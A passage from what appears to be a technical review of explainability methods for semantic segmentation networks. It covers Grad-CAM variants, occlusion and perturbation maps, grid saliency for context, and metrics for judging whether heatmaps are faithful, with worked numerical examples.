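| Seg-XRes-CAM | It pools the gradients within windows |
| Relevance-CAM | It weights each channel by its relevance averaged over the grid |
| Score-CAM | Its weights come from runs on masked images, which are not part of the calculation being explained |
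| Extended-CAM, adapted to segmentation | It sets negative values to zero, and its proof does not cover all the layers of a network like U-Net |

In the 2 × 2 example, the logit is 4 × 2 = 8 if it depends on this channel alone and has no added constant. The elementwise map adds up to 8, but the Seg-Grad-CAM map adds up to 6 because of the averaging. Applying ReLU to the finished map also changes the sum, as it does for classifiers.

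Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues averaged gradients to produce a map for road markings in a real road scene. The map came from an early layer of their U-Net, and nearly every pixel seemed to contribute. When they stopped averaging the gradients, the map became much more sensible, though they caution that it still wasn't necessarily conservative. They argue that Extended-CAM's proof requires each nonlinear layer to behave like a first-order approximation around its current input, and that this condition fails in networks with max pooling and with skip connections that join sets of channels together.

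The objection to max pooling seems too strong for elementwise maps. Suppose a block contains activations of 3 and 1, max pooling keeps the 3, and the next layer doubles it to give a score of 6. The gradients are 2 and 0, so the products are 6 and 0, which sum to the score. An ordinary ReLU inside the network also preserves this sum, but added constants can break it. If a unit computes ReLU(A − 1) and A is 3, its output is 2, but the gradient times the activation is 3. Max pooling is also irrelevant to a map of U-Net's bottleneck, because all the pooling happens before that layer.

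Skip connections complicate class activation maps, but a map of the bottleneck can be correct without adding up to the logit. Suppose the car logit at a pixel is 2h + 3e, where h comes from the bottleneck and e comes through a skip connection. If h is 1 and e is 2, the logit is 8, but only 2 of that comes through the bottleneck, so a correct bottleneck map should add up to 2. To account for the whole logit, a researcher would also have to map the channels that bypass the bottleneck.

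### When the sum matters

Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues want conservative maps, whose values add up to the logit, mainly for comparisons. They argue that comparing maps from different layers or networks is questionable if the maps are not conservative, so their own study of wavelength bands relied on the last layer's activations and weights.

They are right about comparisons of amounts. A researcher can claim that the van supplied half of the evidence for a label in one layer and a quarter in another only if the maps' values mean the same thing in both layers. Values that are shares of the same logit would meet this condition. The usual rescaling for display removes this information, even from a conservative map.

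A conservative map adds up to the logit, but this is not enough for comparing networks, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of 5 for car and 3 for road give the same probabilities as logits of 105 and 103. Two networks could therefore agree on every pixel's probabilities while their conservative maps of the car logit add up to 5 and 105. A map of the difference between the two logits, which is 2 in both networks, would be a fairer basis for comparison.

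Many other uses of a heatmap don't depend on the sum of its values. A deletion test that removes the brightest pixels depends only on the order of the pixels, and doubling every value destroys conservativeness without changing that order. Someone deciding which part of the street to examine first also needs only the order. Researchers can compare networks without a conservative heatmap by hiding the same object in the same images and measuring how the outputs change.

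A map can be conservative, meaning that its values sum to the logit, without being faithful to the network. For example, a program could assign the entire logit to the top left corner of every heatmap and zero to the rest. These maps would be conservative but would show nothing about which areas the network used. Conservativeness is a reasonable requirement for maps meant to divide a score among locations, but it cannot replace a test of whether the network depends on the highlighted areas.

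### Choosing the layer

Maps from the end of a decoder resemble the segmentation for a simple mathematical reason. Suppose the last layer is a 1 × 1 convolution, as in U-Net, and w_ck is its weight from channel k to class c. The gradient of S is then w_ck at every position in M and 0 elsewhere. If M has |M| pixels, the averaged weight is

α_ck = (|M| / N) × w_ck

The factor |M| / N is the same for every channel, so rescaling the map removes it. The remaining sum, Σ_k w_ck × A_k(i, j), is the class's logit at each pixel without its constant. Seg-Grad-CAM therefore gives the same picture for every choice of M at this layer. If M is the dark patch that the network mislabelled as car, the map also lights up every real car in the street. An elementwise map has the same values inside M and is black everywhere else, so neither map adds much to what the logits already show.

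Studies disagree about which layer to use. *Improved Segmentation of Polyps and Visual Explainability Analysis* (2025) uses the final decoder layer, with the predicted polyp as the target region, and claims that the resulting map highlights what contributed to the segmentation and not the background. But if only a 1 × 1 convolution follows that layer, the map will fall on the predicted polyp regardless of what the network relied on. *Trustworthy AI-based crack-tip segmentation using domain-guided explanations* (2025), a study of cracks in materials, found maps from the last decoder layers of a U-Net uninformative because the activations there were sparse and varied little.

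The bottleneck avoids this near-copy of the output, but its grid is coarse. An image 128 pixels wide has only eight positions across after four halvings, and Rheude and colleagues warn that the method fails when so little detail is left. A bottleneck map also leaves out the skip connections, so maps from several depths are more informative than one, provided the researcher chooses the layers before seeing which gives the most convincing picture.

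### Choosing the target region

MathWorks' software tutorial *Explore Semantic Segmentation Network Using Grad-CAM* investigates a mistake much like the dark patch in the street scene. A DeepLabv3+ network trained on CamVid segments a photograph of a car park and wrongly labels some of the road near the tyres as car. The tutorial draws pooled Grad-CAM maps for "road" and "car".

Maps from a layer near the output look much like the segmentation, and the car map is brightest at the centre of each car. Maps from layers nearer the middle of the network highlight the sky for both cars and road. MathWorks takes this to mean that earlier layers focus on areas that are related to a class but not part of it. The sky could also be bright because channels useful for cars or road happen to respond to it too. An elementwise map of the same layer would help to distinguish these explanations.

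MathWorks suggests that the network may have made the mistake because the boundary between tyre and road is poorly resolved, or because the cars' shadows blur it. Both explanations are reasonable, but the maps provide little evidence for or against them. The target score is summed over the whole image, so the maps relate to the label "car" in general rather than to the mistake beside the tyres.

The tutorial also sums softmax probabilities instead of logits, so the pixels in M don't have equal weight in the gradient, as they would with logits. The gradient of a pixel's probability p with respect to its own logit is p × (1 − p), which is about 0.001 when p is 0.999 and about 0.25 when p is 0.55. A single low-confidence pixel at the edge of a shadow can therefore count as much as about 250 high-confidence pixels on a car door. This weighting might bring out a mistake made with low confidence,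 but one made with 99.9% confidence would almost vanish from the gradient.

The table compares the choices that different works have made.

| Work | Target region | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| Vinogradova and colleagues | One pixel, or the whole image | Mainly the bottleneck |
| Hasany and colleagues | Part of an object or organ | Bottleneck |
| Rheude and colleagues | Pixels predicted as the class or object | Mainly the bottleneck |
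| *Improved Segmentation of Polyps and Visual Explainability Analysis* | Pixels predicted as polyp | End of the decoder |
| *A Cascaded Framework with a Cross-Attention-Guided Mamba-CNN Model* | A whole block of the scan | Bottleneck and two decoder blocks |
| MathWorks | The whole image | End of the decoder and three earlier layers |

"The car" can mean either the pixels that the network labelled as car or the region that a person outlined. The predicted region includes any pixels that the network wrongly labelled as car, so a map for it helps to explain what the network did. Sakib and colleagues define M as the outlined region, which leaves out those errors but includes any part of the car that the network missed. At the missed pixels, the map shows evidence for a label that the network did not choose.

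For the mistake in the car park, M should be the mislabelled road beside the tyres. Since the question is why the network preferred "car" to "road" there, a good target score is the difference between the two logits:

S = Σ_(r,s)∈M ( a_car(r, s) − a_road(r, s) )

The subtraction removes evidence that supports both labels equally, as in Finer-CAM. A researcher could then draw the same kind of map for a nearby stretch of road that the network labelled correctly. If the shadow were bright only in the map for the mislabelled area, MathWorks's second suggestion would look more likely. The researcher could test it directly by lightening the shadow in the photograph and seeing whether the label changed to road.

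## Occlusion maps and the influence of context on segmentation

Lightening the shadow in the car-park photograph and running the network again would be an intervention. The researcher changes part of the image and records the change in the target score:

effect = S(x) − S(x′)

where x is the original photograph and x′ the altered one. Suppose that, over the dark patch in the street scene, the logit for car exceeds the logit for road by 3 on average. If covering the van turns this into −1, the effect is 4, and much of the patch probably changes to road.

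An occlusion map shows how hiding each of many parts of an image affects the output. Making one can require only the network's output, but someone has to choose which parts to hide and what to put in their place.

### Sliding a patch across the image

Zeiler and Fergus introduced occlusion in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* to test whether a classifier located the object or merely used its surroundings. They slid a grey square over a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian, the probability fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and if a tennis ball stayed visible, the network predicted "tennis ball" instead.

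In a photograph of a car, the most strongly activated channel in the last convolutional layer responded to lettering, but the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel. An activation map would have drawn attention to the lettering. Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the network locates objects, although they showed only three photographs.

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) later used a 64 × 64 square, moved eight pixels at a time, as a baseline. On a 224 × 224 image this gives 21 positions in each direction, or 441 runs of the network. The size of the square affects the result, because a small one may leave enough of a car visible for the score to stay the same, while a large one may hide both the car and the kerb.

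A single run of a segmentation network gives the logits at every pixel, so the same 441 runs provide maps for every class and every target region. However, a patch on the target region changes the correct output, because those pixels no longer show a car. *Seeing Through the Tool* (2026) pastes surgical instruments over polyps in medical images, hiding up to 60% of the polyp. Some segmentation models labelled only the tissue still visible, while others extended the polyp label across the instrument. A lower car logit under a grey square may therefore just mean that the network detected the square.

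### Random masks

RISE hides many places at once. It makes a 7 × 7 grid in which each cell is visible or hidden with equal probability, enlarges the grid smoothly to cover the image, and shifts it by a random distance. It then multiplies the image by this mask, which darkens the hidden parts to black, and runs the network. After N masks, the map is

RISE(i, j) = (1 / (N × p)) Σ_n S(x ∘ H_n) × H_n(i, j)

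where H_n is the nth mask and p is the average visibility of a pixel, here 0.5. Each value estimates the average score over the masks that leave that pixel visible.

Averaging scores over random masks can reveal redundant evidence, which a sliding patch misses, as Kim and Canny's one-at-a-time masking did. Suppose a score is 1 when at least one of two lane markings is visible and 0 when both are hidden. If random masks hide each marking independently half the time, the average score is 1 across the masks that leave the left marking visible, and likewise for the right. For an irrelevant pixel the average is 0.75, because a quarter of the masks hide both markings. Both markings therefore appear brighter than the background in the map.

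Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for VGG-16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50, about 9 and 18 times as many runs as the sliding square needed. Even then, some maps were noisy. Others were informative. When ResNet-50 found a cow in a photograph of sheep, the map showed that the evidence for the cow lay on a black sheep. Because RISE works the same way for any network, researchers still use it as a control. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), for example, compares it with methods that read a network's gradients or activations.

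### Searching for the smallest mask

Ruth Fong and Andrea Vedaldi replaced random sampling with a search in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (2017). Their mask m has a value between 0 and 1 at each pixel, where 1 keeps the pixel and 0 replaces it. If x_m is the resulting image, they minimise one of two quantities:

deletion: λ Σ_(i,j) (1 − m(i, j)) + S(x_m)

preservation: λ Σ_(i,j) m(i, j) − S(x_m)

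Deletion finds a small area whose removal sharply lowers the score, and preservation finds a small area that is enough to maintain it. In the example with two lane markings, a deletion mask must hide both, while a preservation mask can keep just one. The search typically took 300 steps, each with a forward and a backward pass, so it needs far fewer runs than RISE, but it also needs gradients.

The search easily finds masks that lower the score in the same way as adversarial examples, rather than by hiding the object. One mask had swirls along the rim of a cup, and another had sharp shapes in the sky instead of covering the pole that the network had recognised. Fong and Vedaldi discouraged such patterns by using a coarse 28 × 28 mask, penalising differences between neighbouring values, and shifting the mask slightly at random. The result also depends on λ, which sets how strongly larger masks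 are penalised. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) avoids having to choose λ by fixing the area of the mask in advance.

In a photograph labelled "chocolate sauce", the deletion mask unexpectedly covered a spoon. Hiding the spoon and the jar of sauce separately confirmed that the spoon mattered more. Fong and Vedaldi suggest that the training photographs of chocolate sauce contained more spoons than jars, which seemed true of the images they looked at.

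### What to put in the gap

A grey square can itself change the score, whatever it hides, as Kim and Canny's black patches can. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example that a classifier may label an oval piece of a photograph as a balloon when it appears on a plain background.

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) measured how serious this is by blacking out 16 × 16 patches of ImageNet photographs. Whichever parts of a flatworm they hid, a ResNet-50 predicted an unrelated class, such as "crossword puzzle" or "jigsaw puzzle". When they hid a random half of each image, its predictions were concentrated in a few classes, including "maze" and "carton". The predictions changed quickly even when they blacked out the least relevant patches first, so much of the effect must have come from the black patches themselves.

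The colour of the patches matters too. Jain and colleagues tested LIME, which hides regions in many combinations and fits a simple formula to the resulting scores. They computed each explanation with eight different fill colours. For the ResNet, the regions ranked highest with one colour matched those ranked highest with another hardly better than random rankings would.

Retraining the ResNet on images with half of the patches missing made its outputs much more stable. But the map then explains the retrained network, which may not be the one in use. Transformers offer another solution because they process an image as a set of patches and can run with some left out, whereas a convolutional network needs a complete grid. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) keeps the network and the patches, but gives less weight to altered images the less normal they look.

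Blur looks less artificial than a black square, but it is a poor way to remove a road because it leaves the colours and rough shapes in place. Random noise destroys the road but is also unnatural.

The most natural-looking fill-in comes from inpainting, in which a second network generates content to match the surroundings. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, combined inpainting with a search for the smallest sufficient mask. Each map took 300 steps, with many masks per step, and about a minute on one graphics processor. They tested the method on 1,971 ImageNet photographs. With their strongest inpainting network, a smaller share of the highlighted area fell outside the box around the object than with average colours, blur or noise. Chang and colleagues count highlights outside the box as artefacts, but some could mark context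 that the classifier does use.

Inpainting can also put back what the researcher wanted to remove. In *Inpainting Insights* (2026), an inpainting network redrew three rose hips from traces left at the edge of the gap. Widening the gap by a few pixels prevented this. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) uses a text prompt to steer the inpainting towards another class. It inpaints at most half of the image, because filling larger gaps often just adds an extra object.

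Realistic infill may even be a disadvantage when testing the influence of context. If a researcher removes the pavement around a pedestrian, a good inpainting network will probably paint more pavement, since that is where pedestrians usually stand. The network being tested will then still label the pedestrian correctly, even if it recognises pedestrians only on pavements. To find this fault, the researcher has to supply a background that looks natural but is unusual for a pedestrian.

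### Grid saliency

Most of these methods treat the object and its surroundings alike. Hoyer, Munoz and colleagues (2019), in *Grid Saliency for Context Explanations of Semantic Segmentation*, separate them by never hiding the object. Their method, developed at Bosch, adapts the preservation search to segmentation:

1. Choose a class c and a target region M, such as the pixels that the network labelled as rider, and record the probability of c at each of them.
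2. Replace everything outside M with a uniform colour. Call this image x_M.
3. Lay a coarse mask m over the image. Each cell determines how much of the original context to restore there, and all cells start at 0.5.
4. Run the network and adjust the mask by gradient descent, so that the probabilities in M recover with as little context as possible. Repeat this step 80 to 100 times.
5. Read off the context that remains visible.

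The mask minimises

λ Σ_(i,j) m(i, j) + (1/|M|) Σ_(r,s)∈M max( p_c(r, s; x) − p_c(r, s; x_m), 0 )

with x_m = m ∘ x + (1 − m) ∘ x_M

where p_c(r, s; x) is the probability of class c at output pixel (r, s) for image x, and |M| is the number of pixels in M. The first term is the price of the visible context. The second is the average shortfall in probability, which is zero once every pixel in M is back to its original level.

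Suppose the network gives a rider an average probability of 0.90 in the full image and 0.50 with all context removed. The search minimises the drop from 0.90 plus a penalty of 0.01 for each restored cell, so the total for an empty mask is 0.40. Restoring ten cells that show the bicycle raises the probability to 0.87, for a total of 0.10 + 0.03 = 0.13. Restoring ten more cells of road would raise the probability to 0.90 but increase the total to 0.20, so the search keeps the bicycle and leaves out the road. The road's absence from the map therefore doesn't mean that it had no effect, since restoring it would raise the probability by 0.03.

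If the object alone is enough for the prediction, the mask ends up empty. Hoyer and colleagues found this for some large, clearly visible cars and pedestrians. The uniform background colour can still mislead the network, so in the digit experiment below they tried five shades of grey for each image and chose the one that gave the lowest total without any context.

*MiSuRe is all you need to explain your image segmentation* (2024) instead looks for the smallest part of the image that reproduces the segmentation with a Dice score above 0.9, and it can also hide parts of the object. The search starts from the predicted object, on the assumption that the most important area includes it. This is reasonable for many images, but it makes the method less suitable for discovering that a segmentation depended mostly on context.

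### Digits with a planted bias

Nobody knows exactly how much a network relies on context in real street scenes, so Hoyer and colleagues first built a dataset for which the answer is known. Each image is 64 × 64 pixels and shows a textured handwritten digit, with one background texture in the upper half and another in the lower half. In the unbiased version, all 25 textures are equally common behind every digit. In the biased versions, one texture always appears behind a particular digit, in either half of the image. This texture never appears with other digits if the bias is strong, but sometimes does if it is weak.

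They trained U-Nets on 50,000 images for each of 50 pairings of texture and digit. On unbiased test images, the IoU for the biased digit fell clearly, and fell further after training with the strong bias, so the networks had learned to use the texture. They then drew context maps on a 4 × 4 grid for biased images and measured what share of the highlighted context lay in the half with the planted texture. Random guessing would score about 0.5.

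Grid saliency scored above 0.9 with both strong and weak biases. Context maps from plain gradients, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, scored close to 0.5. Integrated gradients highlighted more context for biased digits, but it also highlighted a lot for unbiased ones, so a user would have trouble telling the two apart. The results were similar for U-Nets with three different encoders.

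This is much stronger evidence than a plausible-looking map, because the planted texture provides a known correct answer to check each map against. The test is still easy, because the texture fills half of the image, while a real cue might be a thin kerb or a distant crossing.

The experiment also showed a limitation of grid saliency, which finds only context that supports a label. Planting a texture behind the digit nine lowered the IoU for four as well, probably because the network classified fours in front of that texture as nines. The maps for four did not show this because the texture was evidence against "four". Similarly, if asphalt makes a network less likely to label a figure as a person, a map for "person" will not show the asphalt. The researcher would have to draw the map for the label that the network gave instead.

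### Which context mattered on Cityscapes

For real scenes, Hoyer and colleagues used the 500 Cityscapes validation images and one network, DeepLabv3+ with a MobileNetV2 encoder. The mask had 16 × 32 cells. They added up the highlighted context by its true label and compared the totals with a band of pixels around each object, which shows what usually surrounds the object.

For riders, the highlighted context was mainly bicycles, although the surrounding band also contained a lot of road, vegetation and building. For cars, it was mostly road, sidewalk and other cars, with less building and vegetation than in the band. For bicycles, the network depended more on sidewalk than on road. These totals cover only large objects and leave out every image with an empty mask, so they show which context the network used when it used any, not how often it needed context. There were also only 39 images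 for riders and 16 for motorcycles.

The team then compared correct labels with errors, using smaller regions as well. The table shows some of the results. Each percentage is the share of the highlighted context that belongs to the class named in the column heading.

| True class | Network's label | Images | Road | Bicycle | Building | Vegetation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rider | Rider | 160 | 17% | 22% | 11% | 9% |
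| Rider | Person | 67 | 13% | 10% | 24% | 10% |
| Person | Person | 217 | 12% | 3% | 22% | 15% |
| Person | Rider | 45 | 9% | 18% | 13% | 10% |
| Pole | Pole | 410 | 4% | 2% | 23% | 28% |
| Pole | Building | 324 | 4% | 1% | 57% | 7% |
| Pole | Vegetation | 145 | 3% | 0% | 8% | 63% |

Bicycles made up 22% of the highlighted context for correctly labelled riders and 10% for riders mislabelled as pedestrians. For pedestrians, the share was 3% when they were labelled correctly and 18% when they were mislabelled as riders. One would expect this if the network relied partly on bicycles to distinguish the two classes.

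The comparison doesn't prove it, because the correct and incorrect labels come from different places in the images. Riders mistaken for pedestrians may more often have had their bicycles hidden behind parked cars, which would leave less bicycle to highlight. The same doubt applies to the poles, because a pole mistaken for a building probably stood in front of one, and the table has no surrounding band for comparison. Removing only the bicycle next to a misclassified pedestrian would be a direct test.

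Hoyer and colleagues examined a COCO photograph in which a network had labelled a cow on a road as a horse. Grid saliency highlighted the responsible context, and when they removed it, the network labelled the animal as a cow. They attribute the error to training images in which horses appear on roads more often than cows do.

Networks also differ in the context they need. In another COCO photograph, DeepLabv3+ with MobileNetV2 used the rails to segment a train, while the same network with a more powerful encoder did not. In *What Pixels Are Enough?*, Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) searched for the parts of a photograph that classifiers need to preserve their output, taking 2,000 steps per image and filling the removed parts with blurred and heavily distorted versions of the photograph. They similarly found that classifiers of different designs often need different parts. A context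 map made for one network is therefore a poor guide to the context another needs, even if both have a similar IoU.

### When relying on context is a fault

Some classes are defined partly by context. A rider is a person on a bicycle or motorcycle, and a network that ignored the vehicle could hardly tell riders from pedestrians. Context also helps when an object is distant, blurred or partly hidden. It becomes a problem when it outweighs clear evidence from the object, or when it reflects a pattern in the training data that doesn't hold elsewhere.

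Suppose a blurred figure's appearance favours "person" by 2 to 1, and the pavement around it favours "person" by 3 to 1. If the two kinds of evidence are independent, the combined odds are 6 to 1. In the middle of the road, where people are rarer, the surroundings might count against "person" by 10 to 1, leaving odds of 1 to 5. It may then be reasonable to infer that the blurred figure is not a person. But if the figure is close and its appearance favours "person" by 100 to 1, the odds on the road should still be 10 to 1, so a network that misses this pedestrian has given the context too much weight.

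Choosing the more probable label can be sound inference and still be a bad basis for driving. At odds of 1 to 5, "person" is the less probable label, but there is still one chance in six that somebody is standing in the road, so the car should slow down.

Grid saliency alone cannot identify the fault. If it highlights the pavement beneath a pedestrian, the pavement raised the probability compared with a uniform colour, but the network might still recognise the same person on asphalt. Changing the background is a more direct test. *Mitigating Context Bias in Domain Adaptation for Object Detection using Mask Pooling* (2025) describes such a test for networks that draw boxes around objects. The test involves pasting objects from road scenes onto random backgrounds and counting how many the network still finds, to see, for instance, whether it can detect a car without a road.

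*ContextShift* (2026) does this more systematically with COCO photographs, also for object detection. It scores how well an object fits a background by how much more often the two occur together than they would by chance, then tests networks on backgrounds that range from typical to unusual. The study also finds the effect of context in the original photographs, so editing flaws, such as unnatural edges around pasted objects, cannot be the only cause. Altering the context during training made the networks less dependent on it and improved their performance.

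Reducing this dependence can also lower accuracy. *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* (2026) trains classifiers to rely less on context and tests them on Hard-ImageNet, which compares images with and without the object. A classifier that relies only on objects should do no better than chance when the object is absent. The new training method did better than competing methods on the main measures of robustness. However, it lost more accuracy on Hard-ImageNet images than on others, so some of the context it gave up had evidently been helping. The paper attributes the larger loss to the small size of the objects, which fill about 14% of the image on average.

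To test a segmentation network for the pavement fault, a researcher could use the same editing method to paste a clearly visible pedestrian onto a different pavement and onto a road. If the network labels the pedestrian correctly only on the pavement, the pasted edges are unlikely to explain the error on the road. The lighting and the contrast with the ground would have to be similar in both images, since dark trousers may be harder to see against asphalt.

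## Measuring whether the highlighted pixels matter to the output

Suppose the test with pasted pedestrians shows that a network labels people correctly only when there is pavement beneath them. A heatmap for "person" that is bright on the pavement and dark on the pedestrian would be faithful, because it marks what the network uses, even though it would look wrong to most people. A heatmap that is bright on the pedestrian's head and legs would be plausible but misleading, because an engineer who trusted it would expect the network to recognise the same person in the middle of the road.

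*Right Regions, Wrong Labels* (2026), a study of segmentation errors, notes that vision networks can be very accurate while relying on backgrounds, imaging artefacts or textures that happen to accompany a label in the training data. A researcher can measure how plausible a heatmap is by comparing it with a person's judgement, usually an outline drawn around the object, but measuring how faithful it is requires changing the image or the network and recording what happens to the output.

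### Overlap with the object's outline

The pointing game, which Jianming Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2016, is the simplest way to compare a heatmap with an object's outline. A program finds the brightest point of the heatmap and counts a hit if that point lies on the object. The score is the number of hits divided by the number of images, so 150 hits in 200 images give 75%.

Comparing a heatmap with an object's outline does not test how the network responds to a change in the image, so it measures whether the heatmap is plausible. If a network detects pedestrians by relying on pavement, a faithful heatmap would miss the pedestrian every time, while a program that always pointed at the pedestrian would score 100%. A program that always points at the centre can also score well on ordinary photographs, because photographers tend to put the main object there.

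A hit requires only one bright point, so the pointing game also does not measure how much of the object the map covers. *Rethinking Explainer Trust* (Somani, 2025) adds measures of coverage and of how far the map spills over the outline, and observes that maps often highlight only part of an object. Poor coverage is a disadvantage for Somani, who wants to use heatmaps to guide a program that segments whole objects, but it is not necessarily a fault in an explanation. If a network recognises a bird species by its beak, for example, a faithful map should leave the wings dark.

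Measuring overlap by intersection over union (IoU) requires a cut-off that separates bright pixels from dark ones. Aksoy (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, shows how much the choice of cut-off matters. Aksoy trained a ResNet-18 to recognise melanoma and compared seven attribution methods on 500 images in which people had outlined the skin lesions. The table gives the IoU for four of the methods, after rescaling each map to run from 0 to 1. XRAI adds up integrated gradients over regions of the image.

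| Method | Cut-off 0.3 | Cut-off 0.5 | Cut-off 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.278 | 0.233 | 0.148 |
| Integrated gradients, averaged over noisy copies | 0.198 | 0.110 | 0.054 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.186 | 0.127 | 0.067 |
| LIME | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.157 |

LIME ranked fourth of seven methods at a cut-off of 0.3 and first at 0.7, although its score stayed the same. Aksoy recommends using the area under the curve of IoU across 19 cut-offs, which put XRAI first. This avoids choosing a single arbitrary cut-off, but it still measures agreement with an outline drawn by a person.

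Object size also affects overlap. On the new measure, Grad-CAM scored 0.046 for small lesions and 0.171 for large ones. A coarse map fits a large outline more easily, so the difference doesn't show that Grad-CAM explained the network better on large lesions. Grad-CAM would probably also score low on distant pedestrians, because they appear small in the image.

### Removing and restoring the brightest pixels

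Deletion and insertion, which Petsiuk and colleagues introduced with RISE, test a heatmap against the network's output:

1. Rank the pixels from the brightest in the heatmap to the darkest.
2. For deletion, remove pixels from the photograph in that order, a few at a time, and run the network after each step.
3. For insertion, start with a blurred or blank image and restore the photograph's pixels in the same order.
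4. Plot the probability of the class against the share of pixels removed or restored, and compute the area under the curve (AUC).

With T equal steps, and p_t for the probability after step t, the area is

AUC = (1/T) Σ_t (p_(t−1) + p_t) / 2

A faithful map should have a small area under the deletion curve, because the probability falls early, and a large area under the insertion curve, because it recovers early. Suppose a network gives "stop sign" a probability of 0.9, and a researcher removes a quarter of the pixels at each step. If the probability falls to 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0, the deletion area is 0.21. If it falls to 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, the area is 0.49.

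The two tests can give conflicting results. Aksoy cites a 2023 comparison by Nielsen and colleagues in which methods that did well on deletion did poorly on insertion, or the reverse. Redundant evidence is one possible cause. For example, suppose an image is made of ten equal pieces, two of which show lane markings, and the score is 1 if either marking is visible and 0 otherwise. One map ranks both markings first, while another ranks the left marking first and the right marking last. For both maps, restoring the first piece brings the score back to 1, so the insertion area is 0.95. The deletion area is 0.15 for the map that ranks both markings first and 0.95 for the other.

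Deletion measures whether the highlighted pixels are necessary for the network's output, and insertion measures whether they are sufficient. A map can pass one test and fail the other even when both are measured correctly, so a study that reports only one gives an incomplete evaluation of the map.

Both tests share the fill-in problem of occlusion maps, because some of the fall in probability comes from the grey or blurred patches themselves. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) counts this among the basic limitations of deletion tests. Another limitation is that their scores are a poor basis for comparing networks, because a fragile network, whose probability drops sharply whichever pixels are removed, gives every heatmap a low deletion area.

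### Average drop and a map that explains nothing

Average drop requires only one extra run per image. The program rescales the heatmap to run from 0 to 1 and multiplies the photograph by it, so that bright areas stay visible and dark areas turn black. If p_n is the probability of the class for image n, and q_n is the probability for the masked version, then

average drop = (100/N) Σ_n max(0, p_n − q_n) / p_n

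where N is the number of images. A fall from 0.80 to 0.60 counts as 25%. Chattopadhay and colleagues introduced this measure with Grad-CAM++ in 2018, together with average increase, the percentage of images for which masking raises the probability. A low drop and a high increase are supposed to indicate a good explanation.

Poppi and colleagues built a counterexample called Fake-CAM in 2021. Its map is 1 everywhere except at one corner pixel, where it is 0. The map is the same for every photograph, class and network, so it explains nothing. But a photograph barely changes when multiplied by it, so the average drop is close to zero. The tiny change raises the probability slightly in some images and lowers it in others, which can give a respectable average increase.

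Average gain corrects for this by measuring how much the probability rises, as a share of the greatest possible rise:

average gain = (100/N) Σ_n max(0, q_n − p_n) / (1 − p_n)

If Fake-CAM raises a probability from 0.800 to 0.801, the image counts as a full success for average increase but contributes only 0.5% to average gain. A map that hides a distracting background and raises the same probability to 0.90 contributes 50%.

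Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) prefer average gain for this reason in *SL-CBM*, and their results include a case that resembles Fake-CAM. They compare classifiers that first score named concepts, such as "horn", and compute the class from those scores. Grad-CAM maps for an earlier classifier of this kind had an average drop of only 0.63%, while the maps from their own design had 3.68%. The average increase was similar, at about 46% for the earlier classifier and 48% for the new one, but the average gain was 0.65% and 13.58%. The earlier classifier's maps may have left most of each image visible. The maps also came from different networks, so the comparison cannot separate the quality of the maps from the networks' reactions to masking.

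Average gain can exaggerate small changes when the network is already confident. A rise from 0.990 to 0.995 counts as a 50% gain, even though it could easily be an accident of the masking.

### Comparing a heatmap with a random order

Removing enough pixels lowers almost any score, so a deletion area means little unless it is compared with the area for pixels removed in random order. Two studies make this comparison in the same way. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) trained a small convolutional network to recognise 38 hand signs. With Mandal, they trained a similar network, *AgroVisNet* (2026), to recognise diseases of radish, potato and pointed gourd. Each study used 200 test images and replaced the removed pixels with a blurred version of the photograph. The table compares random order with the two kinds of map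 they tested, Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++.

| Network | Test | Random order | The two kinds of map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand signs | Deletion (lower is better) | 0.211 | 0.081 and 0.110 |
| Hand signs | Insertion (higher is better) | 0.605 | 0.888 and 0.774 |
| Plant diseases | Deletion (lower is better) | 0.225 | 0.356 and 0.340 |
| Plant diseases | Insertion (higher is better) | 0.902 | 0.932 and 0.925 |

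The better hand-sign map scored lower on insertion than the plant maps, 0.888 against 0.932, but it improved much more on a random order of pixels. It added 0.283, while the plant maps added only 0.030 because a random order already reached 0.902 for the plant network. On deletion, the plant maps did worse than a random order.

Mandal and colleagues explain that a leaf fills most of the frame and shows signs of disease in many places, so removing one compact area leaves plenty of evidence. They conclude that insertion and average drop are more informative for such images. The explanation is reasonable, but they offer it after seeing which tests the maps passed. A gain of 0.030 is also weak support for their claim that the highlighted region is enough for the decision, since random pixels were nearly enough too.

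The control may be partly responsible. Blurring a random tenth of the pixels speckles every diseased spot on the leaf, while blurring the brightest tenth of a Grad-CAM map changes only one or two smooth areas. The two orders therefore differ in the shape of what they remove as well as its position. A fairer control would use the heatmap of a different photograph, or remove blocks of the same size at random. For the hand signs, Grad-CAM did better than scattered pixels on deletion despite this possible disadvantage, which makes that result more convincing.

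Ahmed and Syfullah also found that Grad-CAM beat Grad-CAM++ on every measure, and concluded that its broader maps describe the network better. The average drop was 53.71% for Grad-CAM and 97.40% for Grad-CAM++. Average drop alone would be poor evidence, because it favours maps that leave more of the image visible. But Grad-CAM also did better on the deletion test, which doesn't have that bias.

Both studies also included a randomisation test, and both found that the Grad-CAM maps lost their structure when the network's top layers were randomised. So the plant maps depended on what the network had learned, but removing their brightest areas harmed the output less than removing random pixels did.

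### Retraining the network after removal

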